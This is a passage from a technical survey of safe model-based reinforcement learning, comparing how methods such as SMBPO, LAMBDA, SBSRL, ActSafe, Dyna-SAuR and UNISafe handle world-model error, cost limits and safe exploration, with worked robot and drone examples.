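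Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An action that makes failure inevitable can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma} .$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, so it is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always worth more if

$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}<r_{\min},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

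For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and failure within 10 steps, $C$ must exceed about 0.106 per step, or 10.6 over the whole discounted future. This minimum grows quickly with the delay before failure, because the agent collects reward for longer and discounting shrinks the penalty. $C$ must exceed 1.73 if failure can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500.

The derivation also assumes an environment without noise, where each action either makes failure inevitable or does not. In a noisy environment, the same $C$ can make a risky policy worthwhile. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. With $C=0.106$, its expected discounted total is about 90, the same as a policy that earns 0.9 per step and never fails. The risky policy has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

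So far, the calculation uses the true dynamics. To allow for model error, Thomas and colleagues replace the predicted next state with a set $\hat T(s,a)$ of possible next states. They call the model "calibrated" if this set always contains the true one. The critic then learns from the worst state in the set:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

For a calibrated model, the resulting values never exceed the true ones. If at least one action in a state has a worst-case value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Otherwise the theorem does not apply. Thomas and colleagues expect this to be common far from the data, where the set must be large to contain the true next state.

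Using the minimum instead of the average can change what the drone in the unmeasured current does. From 1.3 m, two of the five networks predict that it will drift into the wall. Suppose a collision is worth −10.6 and any other outcome 50. Staying is then worth −10.6 in the worst case and 25.8 on average. If retreating from the wall is worth 20, the worst-case update favours retreating, while an average favours staying.

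In practice, Thomas and colleagues used the average rather than the minimum because it worked better in their experiments, probably because the minimum was too cautious and discouraged exploration. The minimum may be especially cautious because it picks the worst prediction at each step. For example, if the networks disagree about the direction of a steady wind, the worst case can be a wind that reverses every second so that it always blows the drone towards the nearer wall, even though no single network predicts such a wind.

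The safety theorem no longer covers the algorithm when it uses the average. SMBPO still achieved rewards comparable to those of several safe algorithms without a world model, with far fewer failures, on simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or flipping over. Some of the reduction in failures could come from the world model, which reduces the amount of real practice needed, rather than from the penalty.

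### LAMBDA's optimistic reward and pessimistic cost

A policy that expects the worst in every respect has little reason to try anything new. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, therefore combine pessimism about cost with optimism about reward. Their algorithm, LAMBDA, aims to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d ,$$

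where $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible models and $J$ is the expected reward. The model that gives the highest reward need not be the one that gives the highest cost.

Nobody can search all plausible models, so LAMBDA samples a few. It trains one image-based world model and fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through during training. This takes less memory than an ensemble. LAMBDA then draws several sets of weights from the distribution, simulates the same policy from the same state with each, and keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. For the five predictions at the beginning of this section, it would use the highest cost, 31.

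A multiplier turns any predicted excess over the limit into a penalty on the policy. The update resembles CAP's, but it uses the pessimistic predicted cost rather than the real cost. This lets LAMBDA become more cautious before anything has gone wrong, provided at least one sampled model predicts the problem.

Yarden As and colleagues assume that the plausible set contains the true dynamics. They conjecture, but do not prove, that combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost improves exploration. A few sampled models are also not guaranteed to include one that is pessimistic enough about cost.

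As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. After one or two million steps, LAMBDA was the only algorithm that met the cost limit of 25 in all six tasks. The algorithms without a world model had trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million with a four-legged robot. LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its target, which they attribute to how little the robot could see.

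LAMBDA also found safer policies with more reward than a version that averaged the predictions of five sampled models. Averaging removes both optimism and pessimism, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The results for final policies also provide little evidence about safety during training, when LAMBDA's average cost per step was similar to that of the other algorithms. As and colleagues left open how to satisfy the cost limit while learning.

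### SBSRL's test in every sampled model

Later work took up the problem of safety during training. According to Vignola and colleagues, earlier methods such as LAMBDA lost their theoretical guarantees by approximating the worst case with heuristics. Their own algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and selects each new policy by solving

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\bar f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\;\text{ for every }m,\qquad J_u(\pi,\bar f)\ge d_u .$$

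SBSRL computes the reward with the average model $\bar f$, so it is not optimistic about reward. The policy's predicted cost must stay below the limit in every sampled model, with a safety margin $\Delta$. The last constraint concerns exploration and uses $J_u$, the total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory.

Limiting every model's predicted cost is stricter than limiting the average, but how much stricter depends on the limit. With five models, an average of at most 25 allows one model to predict 125, whereas an average of at most 0.01 prevents any model from predicting more than 0.05. LAMBDA can be stricter still, because it takes the highest predicted cost separately for each starting state. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states. One model predicts a cost of 40 from the first and zero from the second, while another predicts the reverse. Each model's average is 20,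 which would satisfy SBSRL with a limit of 25 and a small margin, but LAMBDA would use 40.

Sampling can miss the models that reveal a safety violation. If 10% of plausible models reveal one, 5 independent samples all miss it with probability 59%, and 30 samples with probability 4%. If only 1% reveal it, 30 samples miss it 74% of the time. These figures apply to a policy chosen before the models are drawn. Training favors policies that pass in the sampled models, so a trained policy is more likely to have a missed violation. Networks trained on the same data are also not independent samples.

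The theory behind SBSRL avoids this problem with a different argument. Vignola and colleagues treat the true dynamics as fixed and assume that they differ from a known prior model by a function of limited size and roughness, with a bound $B$. They then draw functions from a Gaussian process. If they draw enough of them, at least one is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability $1-\delta$. A policy that is safe in every sample is safe in that one too, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining distance. The required numbers are

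$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)},\quad q=e^{-n_s\left(\frac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)},\qquad \Delta=\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n_s}\,T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma} .$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps in an episode and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ is never negative and grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. The algorithm also requires an initial policy that is safe under all dynamics the prior allows. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays below the limit for every policy used during training and for the final policy, although the cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

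Like CAP's penalty, the guarantee is demanding. With four state variables, $B=2$ and $\delta=5\%$, it requires at least 8,900 sampled models, even if $\phi$ is zero. For a drone with one state variable, a noise of 0.1 m, ten-step episodes and a cost of at most 1 per step, a margin of 0.5 requires a sampled model within half a millimetre of the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of models can be large, but found that far fewer were enough in practice.

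The main Gaussian process experiments used 30 samples and a sampling method that the theory doesn't cover, which draws each simulated step independently. For the drone in a steady current, independent draws would partly cancel out and understate the danger. On two simple tasks, neither this method nor the one the theory covers had any violations. A third method, which draws new functions after each episode, had small violations on one task.

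### Exploration as a requirement

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward, but the size of that bonus is hard to choose. SBSRL instead sets a minimum for the total uncertainty along each trajectory. Suppose the minimum is 0.5. If the policy with the highest predicted reward accumulates 0.8, SBSRL can use it unchanged. If new data reduce that total to 0.3, SBSRL has to choose another policy that visits less familiar states and still meets the cost limit in every sampled model.

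Eventually no safe policy reaches the minimum, so SBSRL stops exploring and selects the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. Because all the remaining safe policies have low uncertainty, Vignola and colleagues can prove that the selected policy is close to the best one reachable from the initial policy through safe, gradual changes. The theorem does not cover better policies that may exist beyond a group of unsafe ones.

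The minimum still needs tuning. Exploration ends early if it is too high, because no safe policy meets it, and learning takes longer if it is too low. Safety depends on the separate cost constraints, so a poorly chosen minimum should mainly affect the reward. On a pendulum swing-up task, SBSRL approached the best policy sooner than ActSafe, which explores for several episodes before it uses the reward.

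### SBSRL on a race car

An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks on a real remote-controlled race car. The car made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. Because the car's sensors and motors had delays, the model also needed recent measurements and actions, 45 numbers in total. Each synthetic rollout used one of the five networks throughout, and a single critic estimated the cost separately for each network.

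SBSRL training started with 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. Training then continued on the car for 75 episodes, and the experiment was repeated three times. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL achieved a higher reward than the initial policy and kept the cost under the limit throughout. Its costs were also lower than those of the version that constrained only the average estimate.

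This experiment gives more direct evidence about safety than the Mini Wheelbot's races because it measured collisions and compared the same algorithm with and without pessimism. But three repetitions on one task are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the theorems do not apply to neural networks. In simulation, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training on five tasks, with 25 repetitions of each. MBPO, which has no pessimism, exceeded the limit on some tasks. SBSRL also earned more reward than SOOPER, another 2026 algorithm, which uses a pessimistic cost penalty much as CAP does.

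### Proofs and the versions that ran

All four methods had to relax their theory, or did without one, to work on complex tasks.

| Method | What the safety proof requires | What the complex tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | An error bound from visit counts for every state and action | An ensemble's predicted noise or disagreement, with an adjusted multiplier |
| SMBPO | No noise, and the worst case over a set that contains the true next state | The average over an ensemble |
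| LAMBDA | No proof | The highest cost among a few sampled models |
| SBSRL | A Gaussian process, a bound on its prior error, enough samples and a safe initial policy | Five neural networks |

The difference matters if the cart's five networks all apply dry-floor friction to the wet stretch. Their worst-case prediction is then still a safe stop, the highest predicted cost is zero, and the late-braking policy meets the cost limit in all five models. Each method would therefore approve the policy if it relied on these networks.

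Two of the theoretical versions could avoid this mistake. CAP's original penalty depends on the number of visits, which is zero on the wet stretch even when the networks agree. SBSRL's Gaussian process would include slippery floors if the developer set a high enough bound on the prior model's error. A developer who uses an ensemble can recover some of this protection by adding a penalty for distance from the recorded data, or by including a few models with deliberately low friction.

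### When caution prevents learning

Too much caution can make the problem unsolvable. If every policy exceeds the limit once the penalty is included, CAP's planner looks for action sequences with the lowest penalised cost, which need not be the safest. With a multiplier of 10, a familiar step that causes an accident, with a real cost of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.01, has a penalised cost of 1.1. A harmless step with an uncertainty of 0.2 has a penalised cost of 2, so the planner would choose the step that causes the accident.

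A related problem may explain why the car in the racing task skidded in more episodes with a multiplier of 10 than with a multiplier of 1. CAP counts a step in that task as a skid whenever the predicted cost score plus the penalty is above zero. If the penalty is large enough, nearly every step counts as a skid, and the planner can no longer distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving.

More often, the policy stops performing the task. With a multiplier of 10, the running robot met its cost limit of 152 by hardly moving. Its final cost was 5, and it earned negative reward. Such caution is also hard to unlearn, because the policy collects no data in the places it avoids.

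Caution can reduce reward only slightly when the initial data are good. In a simulated cart-pole task, Vignola and colleagues found that five networks were enough to keep SBSRL within the cost limit, and that more networks gave a wider margin with slightly less reward. To see whether caution is excessive, a developer can compare the predicted and real costs of the same policy. A real cost far below the limit may justify a smaller margin, but only for the states the policy has visited.

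### Risk measures answer a different question

A developer might seek the same protection from a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. A common risk measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. It is useful for aleatoric uncertainty, because a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still have a few disastrous runs.

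But a risk measure over the outcomes of one model is reliable only if the model is right. Suppose the cart's model predicts a stopping distance of 0.41 m with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The worst 1% of predicted stops average about 0.44 m, still short of the edge at 0.5 m. On the wet floor, the cart takes 1.02 m to stop. Using only the worst one in a million predicted stops would not help, because the error is in the model's friction value, not its noise.

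Pessimism about the model does not replace a risk measure either. In gusty air, the drone's networks make similar predictions. From 1.3 m, their predicted collision probabilities range from 21% to 34%, so using the highest one raises the estimate only from 28% to 34%. If the developer wants to avoid rare but very harmful gusts, the cost limit itself has to account for them.

Pooling rollouts from several networks can combine the two, as long as each rollout uses the same network throughout, so that a steady current doesn't change partway through. For the drone, the worst fifth of these rollouts would come mostly from the network that predicts the strongest current.

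In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) make this distinction explicit by averaging over the randomness within each model and applying the risk measure across models. With five models, their main setting gives the worst prediction a weight of 46% and the best 6%. For the predicted costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 31, these weights would give 26.2, between the average of 23 and the maximum of 31.

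The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, in versions of the environment that differed from the one used for training. Its policies met the cost limit in 80% of cases, compared with 51% for ordinary safe training. An unweighted average over the models achieved 74%, so most of the gain came from considering several models rather than from weighting them.

Queeney and Benosman varied each recorded change in the state by up to 20% instead of learning their models from data. This variation represented differences that more training data would not remove, and they left epistemic uncertainty in learned world models to future work. For the cart, such variation would increase the longest predicted stopping distance from 0.41 m to about 0.61 m. A cautious policy would then start braking more than half a metre from the edge, but still too late to stop on the wet floor.

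## Collecting real data while the model is still wrong

A policy that avoids all uncertain regions collects no data there, so it keeps avoiding them. Someone has to measure the friction of the wet stretch, without causing a fall, before the cart can use it. Several algorithms automate such measurements by restricting what the agent may do in the real environment, improving the model with the data the agent collects, and then relaxing the restriction.

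### What the developer has to supply first

None of these algorithms can start without prior knowledge. Eisele and colleagues call safety without such knowledge an ill-defined problem, and *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic. Their two algorithms and UNISafe, an image-based filter by Seo and colleagues, have very different requirements.

| Method | What it needs before safe learning starts |
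|---|---|
| ActSafe, theoretical version | At least one safe policy, a known cost function, and bounds on the unknown dynamics |
| ActSafe, image version | 200,000 steps of warm-up, during which nothing penalises unsafe behaviour |
| Dyna-SAuR | A list of failure states, and 30,000 or 4 million recorded transitions, depending on the task |
| UNISafe, on a real robot arm | 720 recorded attempts, 90 of them failures |

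A definition of failure is usually the easiest item to provide. The developer only has to name the states that must never occur, such as a robot lying on the ground, and the algorithm learns which earlier states lead there. But it will not learn to avoid a failure the developer forgot to name.

Initial data can take much longer to collect. For Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues recorded simulated robots under controllers that kept them roughly upright. The researchers added noise to the controllers' actions, replaced every second action with a random one, and applied no safety constraint. The four million steps would take 18.5 hours to record at 60 decisions per second, whereas the Mini Wheelbot learned to race in 11 minutes. On hardware, a developer would need existing logs or a robot that can fall many times without damage.

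These early failures also don't appear in the published safety results. The warm-up takes up only 4% of the five million training steps for ActSafe's image version, and the paper by As and colleagues compares it to a supervised setting where an agent can practise before it has to be safe. That is reasonable for a robot in a padded room, but for the cart at the edge of the platform, the warm-up could be the most dangerous part of the project.

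### How one safe test permits the next

Suppose the cart's developer knows only that the friction of the wet floor is between 0.05 and 0.5. If the cart starts braking 1 m from the edge at 0.99 m/s or less, it will stop in time for any friction in this range. At 0.99 m/s, the possible stopping distances range from 0.10 m to 1.00 m, so a single stop reveals a lot about the friction. The true friction is 0.2, so the cart stops after 0.25 m. Allowing for measurement error, the developer might conclude that the friction is at least 0.15, which makes a faster test safe.

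| | Lowest plausible friction | Highest speed that is safe for every plausible friction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.05 | 0.99 m/s |
| After a test at 0.99 m/s | 0.15 | 1.72 m/s |
| After a test at 1.72 m/s | 0.19 | 1.93 m/s |

If the developer knew the friction exactly, the limit would be 1.98 m/s. Two tests bring the developer close to that limit, and neither could have ended in a fall if the original range was right.

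ActSafe applies the same principle to whole policies. In its theoretical version, a Gaussian process defines a set $\mathcal M_n$ of dynamics that are still plausible after $n$ episodes. The pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest cost under any of them:

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f).$$

The algorithm starts with the safe policies that the developer supplied. It adds a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ that is already in the safe set satisfies

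$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more the new policy can cost than the old one. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their actions at step $t$, it is

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\{L_c\|\Delta_t\|,\,2c_{\max}\}+T\,c_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\|\Delta_t\|}{\sigma},\,1\Big\}\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how quickly the cost and the next state can change with the action.

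Suppose a drone flies ten-step episodes with a noise of 0.1 m and a cost of at most 1 per step. If the new policy shifts each next state by 2 mm, the second term adds $10\times10\times0.002/0.1=2$. The first term is much smaller and is ignored here. If the old policy has a pessimistic cost of 1 and the limit is 3, the new policy just meets the limit. If new data lower the old policy's pessimistic cost to 0.5, a shift of 2.5 mm becomes acceptable. Better data expand the safe set even though the true costs have not changed.

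To collect these data, ActSafe initially ignores the reward and, in each episode, uses the safe policy with the highest total predicted uncertainty along its trajectory. For the cart, this would be the fastest safe approach to the wet stretch, because the plausible stopping distances differ most at high speed. Once the safe set is large enough, it switches to maximising reward.

A policy that only maximised reward might never run these tests. Nine in ten of the cart's approaches are on dry floor, so it can earn plenty of reward without learning anything about the wet floor. As and colleagues point out that the best policy may be outside the initial safe set, and that common exploration methods do nothing to expand that set. SBSRL addresses the same problem without a separate exploration phase, by requiring at least a set amount of uncertainty along each trajectory.

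### What ActSafe guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best the algorithm can reach by expanding the safe set. Like SBSRL, the algorithm may miss a better policy that is separated from the safe set by unsafe policies.

The proof requires normally distributed noise, a limit on how rough the true dynamics can be, and an initial policy that is actually safe. Guaranteeing a near-optimal policy can also take a very large number of episodes. The bound on that number grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by at least 64. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, so a developer who stops early has a safe policy but no assurance that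 it is close to optimal.

In the Gaussian process experiments, ActSafe relaxed the theory by subtracting a large penalty for predicted violations instead of maintaining a safe set. It took the highest cost among sampled trajectories, and each simulated step used an independent draw, as in SBSRL's main experiments. ActSafe still incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on either of two tasks, a pendulum with a speed limit and a pole on a cart with limited track. A version that used only the average model broke the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower than theirs.

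The image version of ActSafe follows the proof less closely. It trains an ensemble of world models and adds their disagreement, multiplied by a hand-set weight, to the predicted cost. It also uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the cost limit. After the warm-up in three Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe violated the limit of 25 much less than LAMBDA and two other algorithms, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

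The barrier seems to account for much of this improvement. When the group replaced it with LAMBDA's method of enforcing the limit, ActSafe no longer met the constraints throughout training, even with the same warm-up data. A pessimistic cost estimate therefore isn't enough if the policy update can overshoot the limit.

In another experiment, similar to the cart's change of floor, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then continued in another with different motor strength or floor damping. The transfer was not always safe unless the agent used both the barrier and pessimism. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward, but this approach lets a developer replace the dangerous warm-up with practice in a simulator, provided the simulator is close enough to reality.

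Safety constraints don't always slow exploration down. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after one million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller space that ActSafe had to explore. This advantage requires the rewards to be inside the safe area.

### Dyna-SAuR's safe and certain states

ActSafe limits the average cost of an episode. Dyna-SAuR instead checks every action with its safety filter and replaces those likely to cause failure or take the agent out of the region where the model's uncertainty is low.

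The algorithm uses Infoprop's one-step uncertainty threshold to define the certain region $\mathcal E$. It then looks for the states from which failure and uncertainty can both be avoided:

$$\mathcal S_V(\mathcal E)=\Big\{s:\ \text{some policy satisfies } \mathbb P\big[\text{safe and in }\mathcal E\text{ at every step }t\le T\mid s_0=s\big]\ge1-\delta\Big\}.$$

Suppose the wet floor begins 1.5 m from the edge and the networks' predictions disagree everywhere beyond that line. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 0.41 m to stop on the dry floor, so it has to start braking at least 1.91 m from the edge. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.8 m from the edge, it is on dry floor and far from falling, but it can no longer stop before the uncertain part, so its state is in the certain region but not in $\mathcal S_V(\mathcal E)$.

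Dyna-SAuR's filter is itself a learned policy. For each state, it outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, which defines a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If every component of an action $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the permitted actions satisfy

$$w^{\top}a\ge b,\qquad w=\frac{u}{\|u\|_2},\qquad b=(2\|u\|_2-1)\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The direction of $u$ determines which actions are permitted, and its length determines how strict the filter is. Suppose −1 means full braking for the cart and 1 means full acceleration. With $u=-0.1$, the filter permits every action up to 0.8, which is nearly all of them. With $u=-0.75$, it permits only actions of −0.5 or below, so the cart has to brake at half strength or more. If the control policy then proposes 0.3, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, −0.5.

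This boundary is simple enough for a network to learn, but it can't represent every situation. If a car can avoid an obstacle by steering sharply left or right, a filter with a single straight boundary can't forbid driving straight ahead without also forbidding one of the two safe turns.

### Training the filter without real failures

Eisele and colleagues train the filter entirely inside the world model, so that its mistakes do no damage. Each cycle has four steps.

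1. The developer fits an ensemble to all the real data.
2. The filter trains on synthetic rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and certain, and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on leaving that set, which also ends the rollout. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 100.
3. A new control policy trains on synthetic and real data, with the filter checking its actions in both. It loses reward in proportion to each correction, so it learns to propose actions that need none.
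4. The real transitions from these 40,000 steps go into the data for the next model.

The filter's value estimates have a useful interpretation. If $Q$ is the value in a given state, the expected number of steps before failure is at least

$$\log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-Q\,(1-\gamma)}{2}\right).$$

A value of 0 therefore corresponds to at least 69 steps, and a value of 80 to at least 229. These figures apply to the simulated environment, and only if the critic's estimates are correct.

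A filter could avoid all failures by permitting almost nothing, so training also penalises the length of $u$. The filter must also work with more than one policy, so half of the rollouts use the previous control policy with added noise, and the other half use random actions that change gradually. Many rollouts start shortly before an earlier failure, when a correction might still help.

Filter training ends when simulated rollouts under the filter stop getting longer. This test detects that learning has stalled, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter is good enough for real use. A developer of a real robot would probably also want an absolute requirement, such as a maximum failure rate in simulation.

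### How the certain region grows

When the cart drives up to the edge of the uncertain floor and stops, it collects data right next to that edge. The next set of networks may then make predictions that agree slightly beyond it, and if they do, the filter will let the cart go that much further. Dyna-SAuR repeats this process, so the restriction loosens as the data improve.

The process depends on the networks' predictions being accurate just beyond their data. Suppose they wrongly predict dry-floor friction for the first 0.30 m of wet floor. The filter then lets the cart, still travelling at 2 m/s, brake so late that it would stop exactly 0.30 m past the line if the floor were dry. On the wet floor, it takes 0.75 m to stop, so it ends up 0.45 m outside the region the networks treat as certain, but still 0.75 m from the edge. The developer therefore gets the missing data without losing the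 cart.

The cart would fall only if the region had wrongly grown by almost 0.9 m in one round. Small expansions can therefore reveal a shared error before it causes a failure, if there is enough space between the new boundary and the hazard. Dyna-SAuR doesn't directly limit how far the region grows in each round. It expands the region to wherever the networks agree, which could be a long way if they all make the same mistake.

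Eisele and colleagues checked the certain region against the true simulator of a cart with a pole. They tested about 210,000 state-action pairs on each of two slices of the state space, for each of the first five models from one training run. Every tested pair inside the region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the accurately modelled area was considerably larger than the certain region. The uncertainty estimate was therefore conservative on this task. However, the task has smooth dynamics, so the test provides little evidence about sudden changes such as a wet floor.

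### Failure counts and a missing comparison

The experiments covered two tasks, with ten runs each. In CartPole, the cart has to reach a goal at 4.1 m on a track that ends at 4.8 m, without letting the pole lean more than 0.42 radians (about 24°). The starting data were far from the goal, so the region where model uncertainty was low had to grow before the cart could reach the goal. In Walker, a two-legged robot with six controls has to walk without falling or jumping too high.

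After the initial data collection, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on CartPole. On both tasks, it failed at least 100 times less often than three alternatives:

- PPO-Lagrangian, which limits average cost without a world model;
- DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting directly with the task's simulator;
- Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the uncertainty-aware model but has no safety mechanism.

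Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the three safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which is not one of the three, earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. The other methods received the same amount of initial experience before their failures were counted, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

The group also tested which parts of the design mattered. When the filter learned $w$ and $b$ directly instead of $u$, it never became reliable. Without the penalty on the length of $u$, the filter was too strict and the policy earned less reward. Without the special starting states, CartPole had more failures and slightly less reward. Changing $\gamma$ to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on CartPole.

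None of these versions kept the filter while letting the agent enter uncertain regions. Infoprop-Dyna accounts for uncertainty without a filter, and DH-RL has a filter but no learned world model. The results are good evidence for the whole system, but they don't show how many failures it prevented by keeping the agent in the certain region.

On Walker, performance levelled off and the certain region grew less than on CartPole. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is limited in how efficiently it can expand this region in high-dimensional spaces. A likely reason is that the control policy gets no reward for visiting uncertain places and loses reward whenever the filter corrects it, so it has little incentive to approach the boundary. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding active exploration, which ActSafe uses. The number of possible actions is also a problem, because dividing each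 of Walker's six controls into ten levels gives a million combinations, compared with ten for CartPole's single control.

Dyna-SAuR has no formal safety guarantee in the real environment. Safety carries over from the model only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region. Even if the filter never failed in the model, a one-step model error of 0.001 in total variation distance would allow a failure probability of up to 39% in a 500-step episode.

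### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter checks each action by planning, instead of learning a filter in advance. Before the robot executes an action, the filter uses the model to search for a sequence of later actions that would keep the robot safe. If it finds one, it permits the action and stores the sequence as a backup. If not, the robot follows the last backup.

Such a filter can use a new model immediately, whereas each round of training Dyna-SAuR's filter takes about 40 minutes on CartPole and seven hours on Walker. But the search has to finish before the robot's next decision, which leaves about 17 ms at 60 decisions per second. A planner that tries 500 sequences of 30 steps with each of five networks has to make 75,000 predictions in that time. A learned filter needs only one pass through a network and a small optimisation.

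A short-horizon plan, like a short synthetic rollout, can also end before a slow hazard such as an overheating motor appears. The backup sequence therefore has to end in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a drone on the ground with its motors off.

According to As and colleagues, some planning methods guarantee safety during learning but need a lot of computation to run in real time and aren't guaranteed to find a good policy. They add that filters in general can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. If a filter keeps turning the robot back at the same boundary, the data become repetitive and the model doesn't improve where it needs to.

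### UNISafe treats uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe trains a filter for robots with cameras. A classifier assigns each latent state $z$ a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a known failure. Seo and colleagues combine this margin with the ensemble's uncertainty $u$ about the transition that led there:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, which comes from conformal prediction. The constant $\kappa$ sets the relative scale of the two parts. A critic then learns the lowest margin that the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe:

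$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell_t+\gamma\min\Big\{\tilde\ell_t,\;\max_{a}V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

Using the minimum prevents later safe steps from making up for an earlier failure. Suppose a simulated car has margins of 0.5 and 0.2, and the model then wrongly places it in a safe spot with a margin of 0.6 when it should be in a forbidden zone. The lowest margin is 0.2, so the trajectory looks safe. If the uncertainty of that prediction exceeds the threshold by 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 1, the lowest margin becomes −0.3 and the filter rejects the trajectory.

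In operation, the model predicts the result of the proposed action. If the critic's value for the predicted state is above a small margin, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it switches to a backup policy trained with the critic to stay safe.

Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, using data that contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states, meaning those from which failure was unavoidable, and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%. In this task, setting the threshold too high is therefore much more dangerous than setting it too low.

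In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data contained 3,000 attempts, both safe and unsafe, and each version of the filter was then tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
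| Filter trained only on successful attempts | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the ensemble's means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating uncertainty as a failure reduced the share of attempts that failed from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced more than a third of the actions. This comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty better than the experiments with Dyna-SAuR do.

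The simpler uncertainty measure in the last row led to slightly fewer failures, although the difference of two percentage points could be chance, and it left far more attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues call this measure "total uncertainty" and criticise it for including noise. But it is the variance of the means, which is the epistemic part of the usual decomposition, so the comparison doesn't show that removing noise caused the difference in results. The two measures also scale disagreement differently.

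The filter trained only on successful attempts had a failure rate of 28%, so uncertainty was a poor substitute for examples of failure. This makes it harder to collect data safely, because the best filter needed recorded failures, which someone had to cause first. In Jenga experiments with a real robot arm, 90 of the 720 recorded attempts had ended in failure. In replays of 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

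UNISafe learns from a fixed dataset, so the region where its uncertainty is low doesn't grow. Seo and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty as an exploration reward in future work. They also note that the conformal prediction guarantee doesn't cover the safety of the whole system, and that the robot has to start in a familiar, safe state.

### SPOWL's switch between a plan and a policy

All these filters evaluate actions using a model that may be wrong. SPOWL is meant to reduce this dependence on the model by switching between a planner and a learned safe policy. Latyshev and colleagues describe the policy as a stable fallback unaffected by the model's prediction uncertainties.

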